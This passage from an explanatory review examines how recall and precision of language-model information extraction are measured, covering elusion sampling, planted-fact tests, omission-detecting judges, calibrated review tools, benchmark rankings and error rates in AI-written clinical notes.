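With the original reviewers, elusion gave higher recall estimates than the stratified check in five of the six categories. ACEDS, which quotes slightly different figures from the main paper, reports overstatements of 16 to 36 percentage points in the five cases it lists. But elusion gave a lower estimate than the stratified check in category 4, and the two elusion tests in category 9 differed by 51 points. This inconsistency makes the error harder to correct than a bias of known size.

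Harbison and colleagues blame the reviewers' incentives for much of the overstatement. Reviewers know that every document in an elusion sample comes from the discard pile, and that recall will look better if they mark few of them relevant. One category that had no stratified result was so ambiguous that reviewers could justify rejecting almost everything, and its two elusion tests gave recalls of 98% and 100%. Mixing documents from all the piles without telling reviewers which pile each came from removes most of this incentive.

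The stratified figures aren't definitive either. Grossman and Cormack designed the competing tool. Pairs of experienced barristers who read the same documents also agreed on relevance only between 56% and 97% of the time, depending on the category. When few documents are relevant, small differences in strictness can greatly change estimated recall. In the 90,000-document example, a reviewer who wrongly marked 1% of the irrelevant documents as relevant would find about 30 relevant documents in the sample instead of 15, and estimated recall would fall from 90% to 83%. Harbison and colleagues accept recall for comparing systems on the same documents, but not as an absolute standard. Some American courts have nonetheless started to require samples from all three piles.

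For a language model that extracts facts from patient records, the three piles would be the passages it drew facts from, the passages it read but reported nothing from, and the passages the search never returned. An evaluator who samples only the last pile will find facts the search missed, but not facts the model read and failed to report.

### Planting facts in the documents

An evaluator can avoid most of this reading by adding facts to the documents and counting how many the system extracts. Seitl, Kovářík and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the quality of information extraction*, call their version MINEA, for "multiple infused needle extraction accuracy". A language model reads a document and writes short paragraphs about people, products, laws or other items that fit the document's subject but don't appear in it. A program inserts these paragraphs at random points until they make up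 10–30% of the text. The extraction system's score is the share of planted items it finds.

In a test on healthcare business documents, the system found 78% of 695 planted items, including 94% of the laws but only 64% of the medical conditions. With a single pass through each document, GPT-3.5 Turbo found 45%, GPT-4 Turbo 59% and GPT-4o 72%. These models are now old, so their ranking matters more than their scores.

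Matching is a problem here too, even though the evaluator knows exactly what the system should find. For planted "insights", exact name matching gave a score of 18%, while a language model that compared meanings gave 75%. Seitl and colleagues use the highest-scoring matching method for each type of item, which probably inflates the results a little.

A bigger weakness is that planted facts may be easier to find than natural ones. The instructions for writing them call for self-sufficient pieces of information, so each gets its own clear passage. A real allergy might appear as three words in a paragraph about something else, or in a table that the software reads badly. Seitl and colleagues didn't compare recall on planted and natural facts, so the size of any difference is unknown.

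Testing with planted facts is therefore more useful for detecting a bad system than for confirming a good one. If a system misses 30% of facts that have their own paragraphs, it is unlikely to do better with facts buried in longer ones. But finding 98% of the planted facts is weak evidence that it finds 98% of the rest. A hospital could make the test harder by copying sentences about allergies or dose changes from one de-identified record into a test copy of another. It could also annotate a few records by hand and check whether recall is similar for the facts already in them. Even without these steps, repeating the same planted test after each software update would be an easy way to notice a sudden drop in recall.

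### Asking a model what is missing

Many organisations would prefer to have a second language model check the output against the source. Fox and colleagues tested whether these model judges detect omissions in clinical notes. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with a correct note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs the copy lacked a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it contained an added or altered one. When the team tried to remove every trace of a fact, 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

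The first measure, paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge gave the flawed note a worse score than the correct one, with ties counting as half. A judge that guessed would score 0.50. The team tried eight judge designs, varying whether the instructions mentioned completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it judged each note once or eight times. Paired discrimination was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

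In real use, a judge is given one note and has no correct copy to compare it with. Under these conditions, two of the eight judge designs flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions, but they also flagged 32% of the correct notes. The other six flagged fewer than 10% of the notes with omissions and about the same share of the correct ones.

Changing one judge's instructions didn't solve the problem. This judge was the production model whose instructions say that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line changed its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.518 to 0.505. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised it only to 0.556.

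These results come from one GPT-family model with its reasoning switched off. A Gemini-family model with reasoning on did better with one of the same prompts, catching 19–21% of the omissions and flagging at most 4% of correct notes. It was still far better at detecting added or altered content than omissions.

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness in a much simpler task. They removed about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and code changes, gave models both the original and the shortened version, and asked which lines were missing. The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71%. When three of the models had to find inserted lines instead, each had an F1 of about 99.5% on poems. Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single omission in an otherwise good summary would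 be hard to find. The models date from early 2025, and current ones may score much higher.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism language models use to relate parts of a text to each other. Attention works on text that is present, so it has nothing to work on where text is missing. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, performance improved by 35.7% on average. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker would also make the task easier for a person.

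### Listing the facts before checking them

An auditor can mark the omissions in a real summary only after finding them. But a list of facts from the source can serve a similar purpose, because it lets the auditor ask specific questions like "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?" instead of "Is anything missing?"

Fox and colleagues tried two ways of finding missed facts without an answer key. In the first, which they call the pipeline, a model lists the facts in the consultation without seeing the note. Another step removes weak items and grades the rest by importance. A model then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent. It flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the correct ones.

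The second method uses a single prompt, written by an automatic prompt optimiser, to make a model list the facts and then check each one. It caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the correct ones, at about a tenth of the pipeline's cost per note. With the model's reasoning switched off, the same prompt caught 23.0% and wrongly flagged 21.9%, so it barely distinguished notes with omissions from correct ones.

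Both methods were better at catching critical omissions, at 39.7% and 58.9%. The pipeline also identifies the missing fact, so a clinician can check it immediately, while the single prompt gives only a score and leaves the clinician to find the problem.

To see what these rates would mean in a clinic, suppose that 200 of every 1,000 notes have an omission like the ones in the test:

| Per 1,000 notes | Pipeline | Single prompt |
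|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission that it flags | 49 | 74 |
| Correct notes that it flags | 22 | 50 |
| Notes with an omission that it passes | 151 | 126 |
| Share of passed notes with an omission | 16% | 14% |

Most flags would be correct, so they would be worth a clinician's time. But passing the check would offer little reassurance, because the chance of an omission would fall only from 20% to 16% or 14%.

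Most of the improvement comes from requiring a separate verdict on each fact. An ordinary judge that was given the list but asked for one overall score achieved only about a third of the gain in paired discrimination. Averaging the verdicts also loses information, because one missing fact among about 38 barely changes the average. On a subset of the notes, flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% of the omissions, compared with 7.6% when using the average of the same verdicts at the same false-alarm rate.

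One objection is that the test favours the pipeline, because the team built the test the same way the pipeline works, by listing facts from the consultations. The team's best reply is that a fact-listing method with different prompts and a different model for listing the facts did about as well on paired discrimination. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, and sided with the pipeline on all ten. The physician was a co-author but didn't know which judge had given which verdict.

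Neither method is good at detecting when a fact is missing from one part of the note but still appears in another, such as an examination finding that is missing from the examination section but present in the conclusions. The single prompt caught 4 of 57 such cases and the pipeline caught none. It is debatable whether these should count as omissions, since a careful reader of the whole note would still learn the fact.

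The thresholds also did not transfer to real notes from commercial AI scribes. The single prompt flags any note that scores below a perfect 10. In the test, at least 90% of correct notes scored 10. Among the real notes in which a review panel had found no problem, only 55.8% scored 10. The rule would have flagged the other 44%, so a clinic would need to set a threshold using its own notes.

### Learning what clinicians include

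A list of facts is useful only if it separates important facts from trivial ones. MED-OMIT, an earlier method that Lin and colleagues describe, weights each missing fact by how much it affects a simulated differential diagnosis, the list of illnesses that could explain a patient's symptoms. This is sensible for symptoms, but a penicillin allergy might determine which treatment is safe without affecting the diagnosis.

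OmitEHR instead learns what is important from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used. Its developers took 2.9 million sentences from the notes of 5,000 hospital stays and had GPT-5-mini label each sentence by whether the clinician's summary of that stay reflected it. About 6% of the sentences appeared directly, 30% indirectly and 64% not at all. The developers then trained a much smaller model to predict from a sentence and its context whether a clinician would have included its content.

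To check a new AI-written summary, OmitEHR uses this small model to rank every sentence in the patient's notes. It keeps the top 100, and a large language model checks whether the summary covers each one. OmitEHR then shows the reviewer the sentences that the summary doesn't cover. Because the large model doesn't read the whole record, a check costs between 3 and 13 cents and takes less than 20 seconds.

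The cut-off at 100 limits what the tool can find. On average, the top 100 contained 52% of the sentences whose content the clinician's summary reflected, so the tool would not have checked the rest. Even a perfect ranking would have left some out, since a typical stay had about 220 such sentences. Several sentences may state the same fact, so the tool could check more than 52% of the facts.

In a blinded review of 25 hospital stays, two board-certified clinicians judged the ten highest-ranked candidates from OmitEHR and ten from a similar system in which GPT-5-mini rated the importance of every sentence:

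| Confirmed omissions per summary | OmitEHR | Model rates every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| By at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| By both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

OmitEHR did better on either count, and the gap was proportionally wider when both clinicians had to agree. But the clinicians often disagreed. Of the 141 OmitEHR candidates that at least one confirmed, both confirmed only 71. The review also included no sentences that the summary already covered, so it can't show how often the clinicians would have confirmed a candidate that wasn't an omission.

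Lin and colleagues point out that these figures measure the precision of the tool's flags, not its recall. A reviewer who confirms five omissions in a summary still doesn't know how many others there are.

Because OmitEHR learned from clinicians, it will treat whatever they usually leave out as unimportant, and the audit of reference notes found that they leave out material facts too. The model learned from one section of the discharge summary, the account of the hospital stay. If clinicians at that hospital normally record allergies in another section, the model may rank allergies low even when a summary has no other place for them.

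### Setting thresholds with a statistical guarantee

OmitEHR limits how much the reviewer has to read but doesn't guarantee how many omissions it will find. *CARE* instead sets a limit on missed omissions and shows the reviewer as many sentences as that limit requires.

A judge model gives every source sentence one score for importance and another for how likely it is that the summary left it out. CARE shows the reviewer any sentence that exceeds a threshold on both. To choose the thresholds, its developers used documents in which GPT-5 had already labelled the true omissions. The loss for each document is the share of these omissions that CARE fails to show:

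$$\text{Loss} = \frac{\text{true omissions not shown}}{\text{true omissions}}$$

A document with no omissions has a loss of zero. Calibration starts with the lowest pair of thresholds, which shows the reviewer the entire source, and moves through stricter pairs in an order fixed in advance. At each step, a statistical test checks whether the average loss is convincingly below a target, which was 15% in the main experiments. The procedure stops at the first pair that fails, then chooses the passing pair that gives the reviewer the least to read. If no pair passes, the reviewer sees the entire source.

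The guarantee is that, with 95% confidence in the calibration, the average loss over similar documents will be no more than 15%. It requires at least 19 labelled documents. Eighteen would be too few even if CARE missed nothing in them, because a system with an average loss of 15% could do the same with a probability of up to $0.85^{18}$, or 5.4%, which is just over the 5% allowed.

In tests on five kinds of document, the average loss was between 2.0% and 10.4%, well within the target. But an average over documents is a poor guide to the loss for any one patient. If half of the documents have no omissions, CARE could miss 30% of the omissions in the other half and still meet the target. In the long documents, it missed at least one omission 56–94% of the time.

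The guarantee also depends on GPT-5's omission labels, which it based on a single human-written summary of each document. When two clinicians labelled a small set of consultation notes themselves, the average loss was 6.7% by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's. A hospital could calibrate CARE on its own clinicians' labels, but it would first have to choose which clinicians' labels to use.

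Controlling omissions this way takes far more reading than controlling wrong facts. For one hospital's discharge summaries, CARE flagged an average of 8 summary sentences per document as possible hallucinations, but to control omissions it had to show the reviewer 236 source sentences, about two thirds of the record. The target for hallucinations was arguably stricter, because missing even one counted as a failure for the whole document. On short radiology reports, however, CARE showed only 2 source sentences per document.

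The three clinicians found only about half of the omissions unaided. With CARE's help, they and the tool together pointed out 79.0%, and reviews took no longer. The clinicians themselves highlighted only 60.3%, an improvement that could be due to chance, and they highlighted only about half of the omissions that CARE pointed out. When a model checked the edited summaries, omissions had fallen by similar amounts with and without the tool, so there is no good evidence yet that showing clinicians more omissions leads them to correct more.

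## How systems change places on extraction benchmarks

Extraction benchmarks usually rank systems by one score, which can hide that another score would put a different system first. In November 2026, Tan, D'Souza and Auer published both precision and recall for five language models in *Diagnosing the Limits of Large Language Models for Structured Scientific Evidence Extraction*. They tested the models on 52 research papers from five fields, with 9 to 11 papers per field. The March 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the only closed model. The other four were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

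One group of tasks requires answers about a whole field, such as how many countries its studies cover or their median sample size. The model has to find the value in each paper, merge the values into one list and calculate the answer. With all of a field's papers in a single prompt, Google's open model Gemma 4 reached 95.4% precision and 81.1% recall on the merged lists. GPT-5.4 had slightly lower precision, at 94.8%, but higher recall, at 86.9%. The other three models scored lower than these two on both measures.

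Gemma 4 has higher precision and GPT-5.4 has higher recall, but only the difference in recall is large enough to mean much. With four questions and 52 papers, each average rests on at most 208 scores per run, so changing about one score from 0% to 100% could account for Gemma 4's 0.6-point lead in precision. Tan and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 only once, while Gemma 4's F1 on this task had a standard deviation of 0.8 points across three runs. If we treat the averages as counts for 100 wanted items, GPT-5.4 reports about one more wrong item than Gemma 4 and finds about six more correct ones. Gemma 4 would be the better choice only if a wrong item were about seven times as bad as a missed one.

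Reversals in small tests are even less reliable. *OpenExtract* (2026) compared models on 150 data points from 10 health papers. One model had 84.6% precision and 81.3% recall, and another had 82.0% on both. The second model's lead in recall amounts to about one data point.

### Reading the papers one at a time

Tan and colleagues also tried a procedure in which the model reads each paper separately and a final call merges the results. On the lists of countries and sample sizes, Gemma 4 overtook GPT-5.4 on F1, rising from 86.7% to 89.5% while GPT-5.4 fell from 90.1% to 83.3%. Gemma 4's precision (94.1%) stayed above its recall (87.3%).

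Recall rose above precision on a harder group of lists, which covers the variables, statistical methods and relationships that the papers report:

| Model | Precision, all papers at once | Recall, all papers at once | Precision, one at a time | Recall, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.3% | 59.8% | 60.5% | 72.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 69.7% | 49.6% | 65.6% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 3.5 (122B) | 45.1% | 39.9% | 61.7% | 57.5% |
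| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.4% | 42.1% | 60.5% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 (9B) | 50.9% | 39.1% | 61.0% | 51.2% |

Only Gemma 4 and MiniMax-M2.5 switched from higher precision to higher recall. The paper counts GPT-5.4 among the models that switched, but its recall was already higher than its precision when it read everything at once. Both Qwen models had higher precision than recall under both procedures.

Gemma 4 leads on precision and GPT-5.4 on recall in both halves of the table. When all the papers are in one prompt, the leads are 17 and 10 points respectively, so the choice of measure matters a great deal. The leads shrink to 5 points and 1 point when each prompt contains one paper.

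When Gemma 4 read papers separately, its lists of countries and sample sizes improved, but the share of its final answers that were exactly right fell from 45% to 30%. One missing or duplicated country is enough to make a count wrong. On the harder group, the five models averaged only 2.3% correct final answers across the two procedures.

On simpler tasks, where the models had to give each study's country, sample size or population from a single prompt, the larger Qwen model led on both precision (76.0%) and recall (76.4%). The two measures agree partly because precision and recall must be equal if every paper has one sample size and a system always reports one.

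One annotator wrote the whole answer key, which makes the absolute scores less certain than the comparisons between models. The team also repaired badly formatted output before scoring. When the models read papers one at a time, the larger Qwen model produced unusable formatting in 41.5% of the outputs checked and the smaller one in 65.4%.

### Cautious and indiscriminate models

The gaps are much wider in a test on patients' messages. Fodeh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EPPCMINERBEN*, took 752 messages between patients and clinicians at Yale New Haven Hospital and had annotators mark the phrases that served particular purposes. "It is not showing up on my appointment list", for instance, gives information about an appointment. The table has results for four of the 13 models, with no examples in the prompt and with two:

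| Model | Released | Precision, no examples | Recall, no examples | Precision, two examples | Recall, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | March 2025 | 79.6% | 55.1% | 77.7% | 57.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 74.1% | 84.3% | 85.7% | 80.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 58.7% | 89.8% | 74.3% | 84.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 27.0% | 86.1% | 24.0% | 75.1% |

Without examples, QwQ-32B had the highest precision of all 13 models, Llama 3.3 70B the highest recall and Llama 3.1 70B the highest F1 (78.9%). With two examples, Llama 3.1 70B also had the highest precision.

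QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, missed almost half of the marked phrases. Even so, when neither prompt contains examples, it is a better choice than Llama 3.1 70B for an organisation that considers extracting a wrong phrase more than about twice as bad as missing a right one.

The case for the small Llama model is far weaker. Its recall is almost two points higher than Llama 3.1 70B's, so someone ranking by recall alone would choose it. But for every 100 phrases in the key, it would return about two more correct phrases than the 70B model and about 200 more wrong ones.

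Fodeh and colleagues suggest that small models get high recall and low precision by copying large portions of the text. This explanation is incomplete because their scoring rule accepts any passage that contains a marked phrase, so copying a whole sentence would raise recall without lowering precision. The low precision more likely comes from extra passages that match nothing in the answer key.

The table is good evidence that models with similar F1 scores can make very different errors. QwQ-32B and Llama 3.3 70B are six points apart on F1 but 35 points apart on recall. The models are old, though, so the table is a poor guide to what to buy.

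### Does high recall signal hallucination?

*Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (Yoon, Ashraf and colleagues, November 2025) argues that recall close to 100% indicates hallucination rather than success. The researchers tested seven open models on eight American dam licences, which they split into 209 passages. They asked for 17 fields from each passage, such as the dam's name, its minimum water flow and its generating capacity. A typical passage contains few of these, so a good system should leave most fields blank.

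The results from the simplest prompt, which asked for all 17 fields at once, were:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.6B | 21.1% | 97.5% | 34.8% |
| Llama 1B | 18.9% | 98.7% | 31.8% |
| Llama 3B | 21.0% | 95.0% | 34.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 62.9% | 49.0% | 55.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 69.7% | 57.5% | 63.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 69.1% | 86.2% | 76.7% |
| Llama 70B | 58.6% | 87.5% | 70.2% |

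The three smallest models filled in far too much. Across the four extraction prompts, their runs with recall of 93% or more had precision between 15% and 27%. One small model reached 43% precision with a different prompt, but its recall in that run was only 62%.

High recall is still a bad test for hallucination. Qwen 32B and Llama 70B had recall of 86–88% and the two best F1 scores in the table, while Qwen 14B found less than half of the wanted values, and more than a third of the values it reported were wrong. Low precision shows the small models' flaw directly, so an evaluator doesn't need to infer it from recall.

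Some of the recall figures also can't be recall in the usual sense. Yoon and colleagues had each model extract values with the simplest prompt, then check them and reject the doubtful ones. Rejecting values can't recover a missed one, yet Qwen 14B's recall rose from 49% to 100% after this check. The set of facts in the denominator may have changed between the two calculations. Whatever the cause, several models' perfect recall after checking is weak evidence for a theory about hallucination.

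The answer key is also open to doubt, because GPT-4o mini wrote it and was told to include only values that the text explicitly supported. The researchers loosened the evaluation after the first version rejected too much. Some of the small models' "hallucinations" could be real values that GPT-4o mini left out, although this is unlikely to explain precision as low as 20%.

### Data extraction for systematic reviews

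In a systematic review, researchers collect the studies on a question and copy their methods and results into tables. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, tested three models on this task using 58 clinical trials on high blood pressure, diabetes and bone conditions. The models were GPT-4o-mini (July 2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) and Grok-3 (April 2025).

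For statistical results, such as means and confidence intervals, the leader depended on both the measure and the prompt:

| Prompt | Gemini precision | Gemini recall | Grok precision | Grok recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | 91.1% | 44.5% | 93.9% | 38.9% |
| General, then review your own answer | 90.5% | 44.1% | 92.8% | 46.4% |
| Tailored to the medical topic | 95.2% | 76.0% | 92.1% | 69.7% |

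With general instructions, Grok had the highest precision and Gemini the highest recall. Grok led on both after the models reviewed their own answers, and Gemini led on both with tailored prompts. GPT-4o-mini trailed throughout. Grok had the highest precision and recall with every prompt for the other two kinds of information, risk of bias and basic facts about each study.

Tailored prompts raised recall by an average of 14.8 percentage points across all models and kinds of information, though Li and colleagues describe the improvement as up to 15%. For statistical results, recall rose by about 31 points for both Gemini and Grok, with little change in precision.

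A gain this large suggests that many of the omissions came from unclear instructions. The answer key contained only the measurements that earlier reviews had used, and the tailored prompts named those measurements. The prompt for bone studies, for instance, told the model to focus on bone density at the hip and spine. The general prompt didn't specify which of a trial's many results the reviewers wanted. Missing fields made up 87.8% of all errors in the study, but that figure doesn't show that the models were unable to find those fields.

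Newer models are harder to tell apart by F1. *EviStreams* (2026) tested three 2026 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on four collections of medical and dental studies. Three of the collections together included 82 scored studies. Claude and Gemini were within 0.03 of each other on every collection, and GPT trailed by at most about 0.05. F1 scores ranged from 0.741 to 0.898, depending mainly on the collection.

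The paper concludes that users can choose a provider based on factors such as cost. An F1 score alone can't support that conclusion, as the earlier comparison of systems A and B showed. A review team would need to compare the three models' precision and recall before treating them as interchangeable.

### Newer models and more reasoning

Some of the most recent published precision and recall figures come from a related task called screening, in which a model uses titles and abstracts to select studies for a review. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) tested new models between May and September 2026 on 1,993 records about depression, of which 280 were relevant. Each model estimated the probability that a record was relevant, and the tool normally kept records that scored at least 50%.

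The percentages translate into these approximate counts:

| System | Recall | Precision | Relevant records missed | Irrelevant records kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 92.9% | 49.1% | 20 | 270 |
| GPT-5.6, medium reasoning | 91.4% | 64.3% | 24 | 142 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 50% threshold | 88.9% | 72.2% | 31 | 96 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 5% threshold | 97.5% | 38.9% | 7 | 429 |

With reasoning turned on, GPT-5.6 kept about 128 fewer irrelevant records but missed about 4 more relevant ones. Turning it on is therefore worthwhile unless missing a relevant record is more than about 32 times as bad as keeping an irrelevant one.

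Even two scores that both favour recall can rank a model's reasoning settings differently. *SciLitBench* (2026), a benchmark for literature reviews, selects screening models by F2, because a missed study disappears from every later stage. By F2, GPT-5.6 does better with medium reasoning than without reasoning (84.3% against 78.8%). *TiAb Review Plugin* uses F7, which gives a missed study 49 times the weight of a wrongly kept one. By F7, GPT-5.6 does slightly better without reasoning (91.3% against 90.6%).

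The two most recent Gemini Flash models had the highest precision and lowest recall of their line. At any given level of recall, however, they were no more precise than the configuration the researchers already used, so these scores do not show a change in ability. Comparing models only at the default threshold may mostly measure how cautious each one is at that setting. Comparing their precision at the same recall, say 95%, would be fairer.

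### Long lists of records

LlamaIndex built one of the two benchmarks named ExtractBench and also sells a document extraction service. The benchmark came out in mid-2026 together with a new version of that service, Agentic Plus, which ranked first. Zhang and colleagues made the documents and scoring code public, so competitors can check the results, but the company chose which problems to include.

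Its most useful result concerns length. The 17 documents in its long group contain repeated records, with up to 26,725 rows in one document. These are F1 scores that LlamaIndex published for six of the 14 systems:

| System | All 370 documents | Short documents (up to 10 pages) | Long documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaIndex Agentic Plus | 95.6% | 96.6% | 94.4% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 93.6% | 95.7% | 78.9% |
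| Reducto Deep Extract | 90.4% | 94.2% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 87.3% | 93.1% | 26.8% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 90.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.8% | 87.9% | 27.9% |

Qwen3.6 and Claude Code are practically tied overall, but Claude Code is 61 points ahead on long documents. The overall average barely reflects this gap because long documents make up less than 5% of the benchmark. Codex and Claude Code, two coding agents that can write and run programs while they work, also rank in opposite order on short and long documents.

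The low scores come mostly from omissions. On documents longer than 50 pages, the commercial general-purpose models all had high precision but recall below 35%. According to LlamaIndex, Gemini 3.5 Flash often reads individual values correctly but stops before the end of a long list, so spot checks of its output would find few errors.

The vendor's interest in the outcome is a weak reason to doubt this result, since a rival product and a general coding agent also did well on long documents. It is a better reason to doubt the two-point gap between Agentic Plus and Codex across the whole benchmark.

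Values extracted from long documents can be hard to check, even with newer systems. *ExtractBench Pro* (November 2026) tested 18 systems, including Codex with GPT-6 Astra, partly on whether they could point to the place on the page that supports a value. On very long single pages, the best coding agent had an F1 of 27.7% on this measure, and the specialised extraction services scored zero.

### What pushes systems towards each error

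Long inputs and long lists tend to produce omissions. Splitting the input often helps. When Gemma 4 read one paper at a time, its recall on the harder lists rose by 22 points, but its precision fell by 4 points because reading papers separately also gives a model more opportunities to report something irrelevant.

Fields that are usually blank encourage over-reporting, at least in small models. Requests with no obvious stopping point also encourage it. When Tan and colleagues asked for the variables and statistical methods in a whole field's papers, all five models had higher recall than precision. GPT-5.4 reached 78.6% recall and 69.9% precision. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* (2026) tested models from 2025 on 24 cancer papers and found that Gemini models too readily judged that a paper met a scientific criterion, though outright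 hallucinations were rare.

Stronger models may report true facts that nobody asked for. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) tested leading models on 18 articles about how proteins bind calcium. GPT-5.5 extracted 99.5% of the binding strengths correctly, but the models also frequently returned unrequested results from the articles.

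Prompts have less predictable effects. Naming the wanted facts in the prompt greatly improved recall in the Massey study. Adding examples made the two large Llama models more precise and slightly less complete, but made the small one worse on both measures.

Asking a model to review its own answer can decrease or increase the number of values it misses. Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, using three models from 2024 on 36 sepsis studies. In the first round of tests, self-review reduced Gemini 1.5 Pro's missing outcome values from 136 to 73, but increased ChatGPT-4o's from 62 to 77 and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 26 to 41.

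## Medical records: omissions, hallucinations and their severity

Studies of AI-written medical notes and summaries differ widely on whether missed facts or wrong facts are more common. In one study, missed facts outnumber wrong facts by nine to one, and in another, wrong facts outnumber missed facts by nearly three to one. These studies rarely have a ready-made answer key, so reviewers compare the text with its source and count the errors they find. They usually report the count as a rate, so the results depend on what they count and what they divide by.

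### One set of errors, two denominators

Asgari and colleagues did the largest of these manual reviews in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025). They ran 18 experiments with 25 notes each, most of them written by GPT-4 from transcripts of mock primary-care consultations. Two doctors checked each of the 450 notes for sentences the transcript didn't support (hallucinations) and for clinically relevant sentences in the transcript that the note left out (omissions). An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. By this definition, 44% of hallucinations were major, but only 17% of omissions were.

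The doctors found 191 hallucinated sentences among 12,999 note sentences, and 1,712 omitted sentences among 49,590 transcript sentences. Of these, 84 hallucinations and 286 omissions were major. The same counts give very different comparisons depending on the denominator:

| Measure | Hallucinations | Omissions | Omissions per hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| All errors, share of sentences | 1.47% | 3.45% | 2.3 |
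| All errors, per note | 0.42 | 3.80 | 9.0 |
| Major errors, share of sentences | 0.65% | 0.58% | 0.9 |
| Major errors, per note | 0.19 | 0.64 | 3.4 |

Major hallucinations are slightly more common than major omissions per sentence, but major omissions are more than three times as common per note. The per-sentence comparison divides hallucinations by the number of sentences in the notes and omissions by the number in the transcripts. Because the transcripts have 3.8 times as many sentences, this makes omissions look 3.8 times rarer relative to hallucinations.

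The per-note figures are more useful for choosing a system, because total harm depends on how many errors of each kind there are. Asgari and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are more likely than omissions to affect care, which is true of a single error picked at random. But a typical note has so many more omissions that major hallucinations would do more total harm only if each were at least 3.4 times as harmful as a major omission.

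Subtracting the 3.45% omission rate from 100% also doesn't give recall. Recall is the share of the facts belonging in the note that the note actually contains, whereas the omission rate is a share of all transcript sentences, including greetings and small talk. Another 110 sentences of small talk per consultation would have halved the omission rate without improving the notes. If a fifth of the transcript sentences held something that belonged in the note, the 1,712 omissions would be 17% of those sentences, and recall would be about 83%. If half of them did, recall would be about 93%. The paper doesn't give the number of relevant sentences, so readers can't calculate recall from its published totals.

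The 1.47% hallucination rate is much closer to one minus precision, because the doctors checked every sentence in the notes for support. But it is a rate per sentence, not per fact, and it counts hallucinations in the wide sense. Only 43% of the hallucinations were fabrications, and another 30% were negations, where the note contradicted what someone said in the consultation.

Neither percentage describes a single system, because the 18 experiments included clinician-written notes, a deliberately bad note that a model had to repair, and a method that the team tested and rejected. The rejected method produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Without that method, there would be about four major omissions for every major hallucination.

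### Prompts that reduced errors and a step that added them

The experiments are more informative about how to change the error rates than about what the rates are. In Experiment 3, the prompt told GPT-4 that every decision was "life or death" and that it must not add anything. Experiment 8 kept the ban on additions but replaced the warning with specific requests, such as recording whether the patient has any drug allergies, listing each medicine with its dose and frequency, preserving quantities and including important symptoms that the patient denied. It also let the model write "unknown" when the transcript gave no status for a problem. Experiment 5 extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note.

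| Errors in 25 notes | Experiment 3: first structured prompt | Experiment 8: specific requests | Experiment 5: facts extracted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major hallucinations | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| Major omissions | 24 | 10 | 47 |
| Minor omissions | 114 | 74 | 188 |

The fall from 4 major hallucinations to 1 could easily be chance, but the fall in omissions is too large to dismiss as chance. It also agrees with the tests on systematic reviews, where prompts that named the wanted facts greatly improved recall. Compared with the company's original prompt, experiment 8 had fewer omissions but slightly more hallucinations, mostly minor ones.

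In a separate series, the model filled in a structured form. Better instructions cut major omissions from 61 to 0 and minor ones from 130 to 54, while hallucinations went from 4 to 3. Finding no major omissions in 25 notes is still compatible with one in about every nine notes. The team's method requires each new experiment to use the same consultations as its baseline, which makes the comparisons fair. But by the end the team had adjusted its prompts to those consultations, so error rates on new ones would probably be higher.

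The extraction step probably failed because the model wrote the note from the list of facts instead of the transcript. If it dropped or distorted a fact while making the list, it had little chance to recover that fact when writing the note. Listing the facts first does help a model check a finished note, so a developer could keep the list for checking and have the model write the note from the full transcript.

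All of the paper's authors worked for Tortus AI, and the baseline prompts came from the company's own product. This affiliation matters most for the claim that the best prompts produced fewer errors than human note-takers. To support it, the paper compares the model's major errors with an earlier study's count of all errors, which was 1 error and 4 omissions per human-written note. With minor omissions included, experiment 8 had 3.4 omissions per note, slightly below the human figure. In the team's own comparison, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions.

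### Counts from charts, emergency visits and AI scribes

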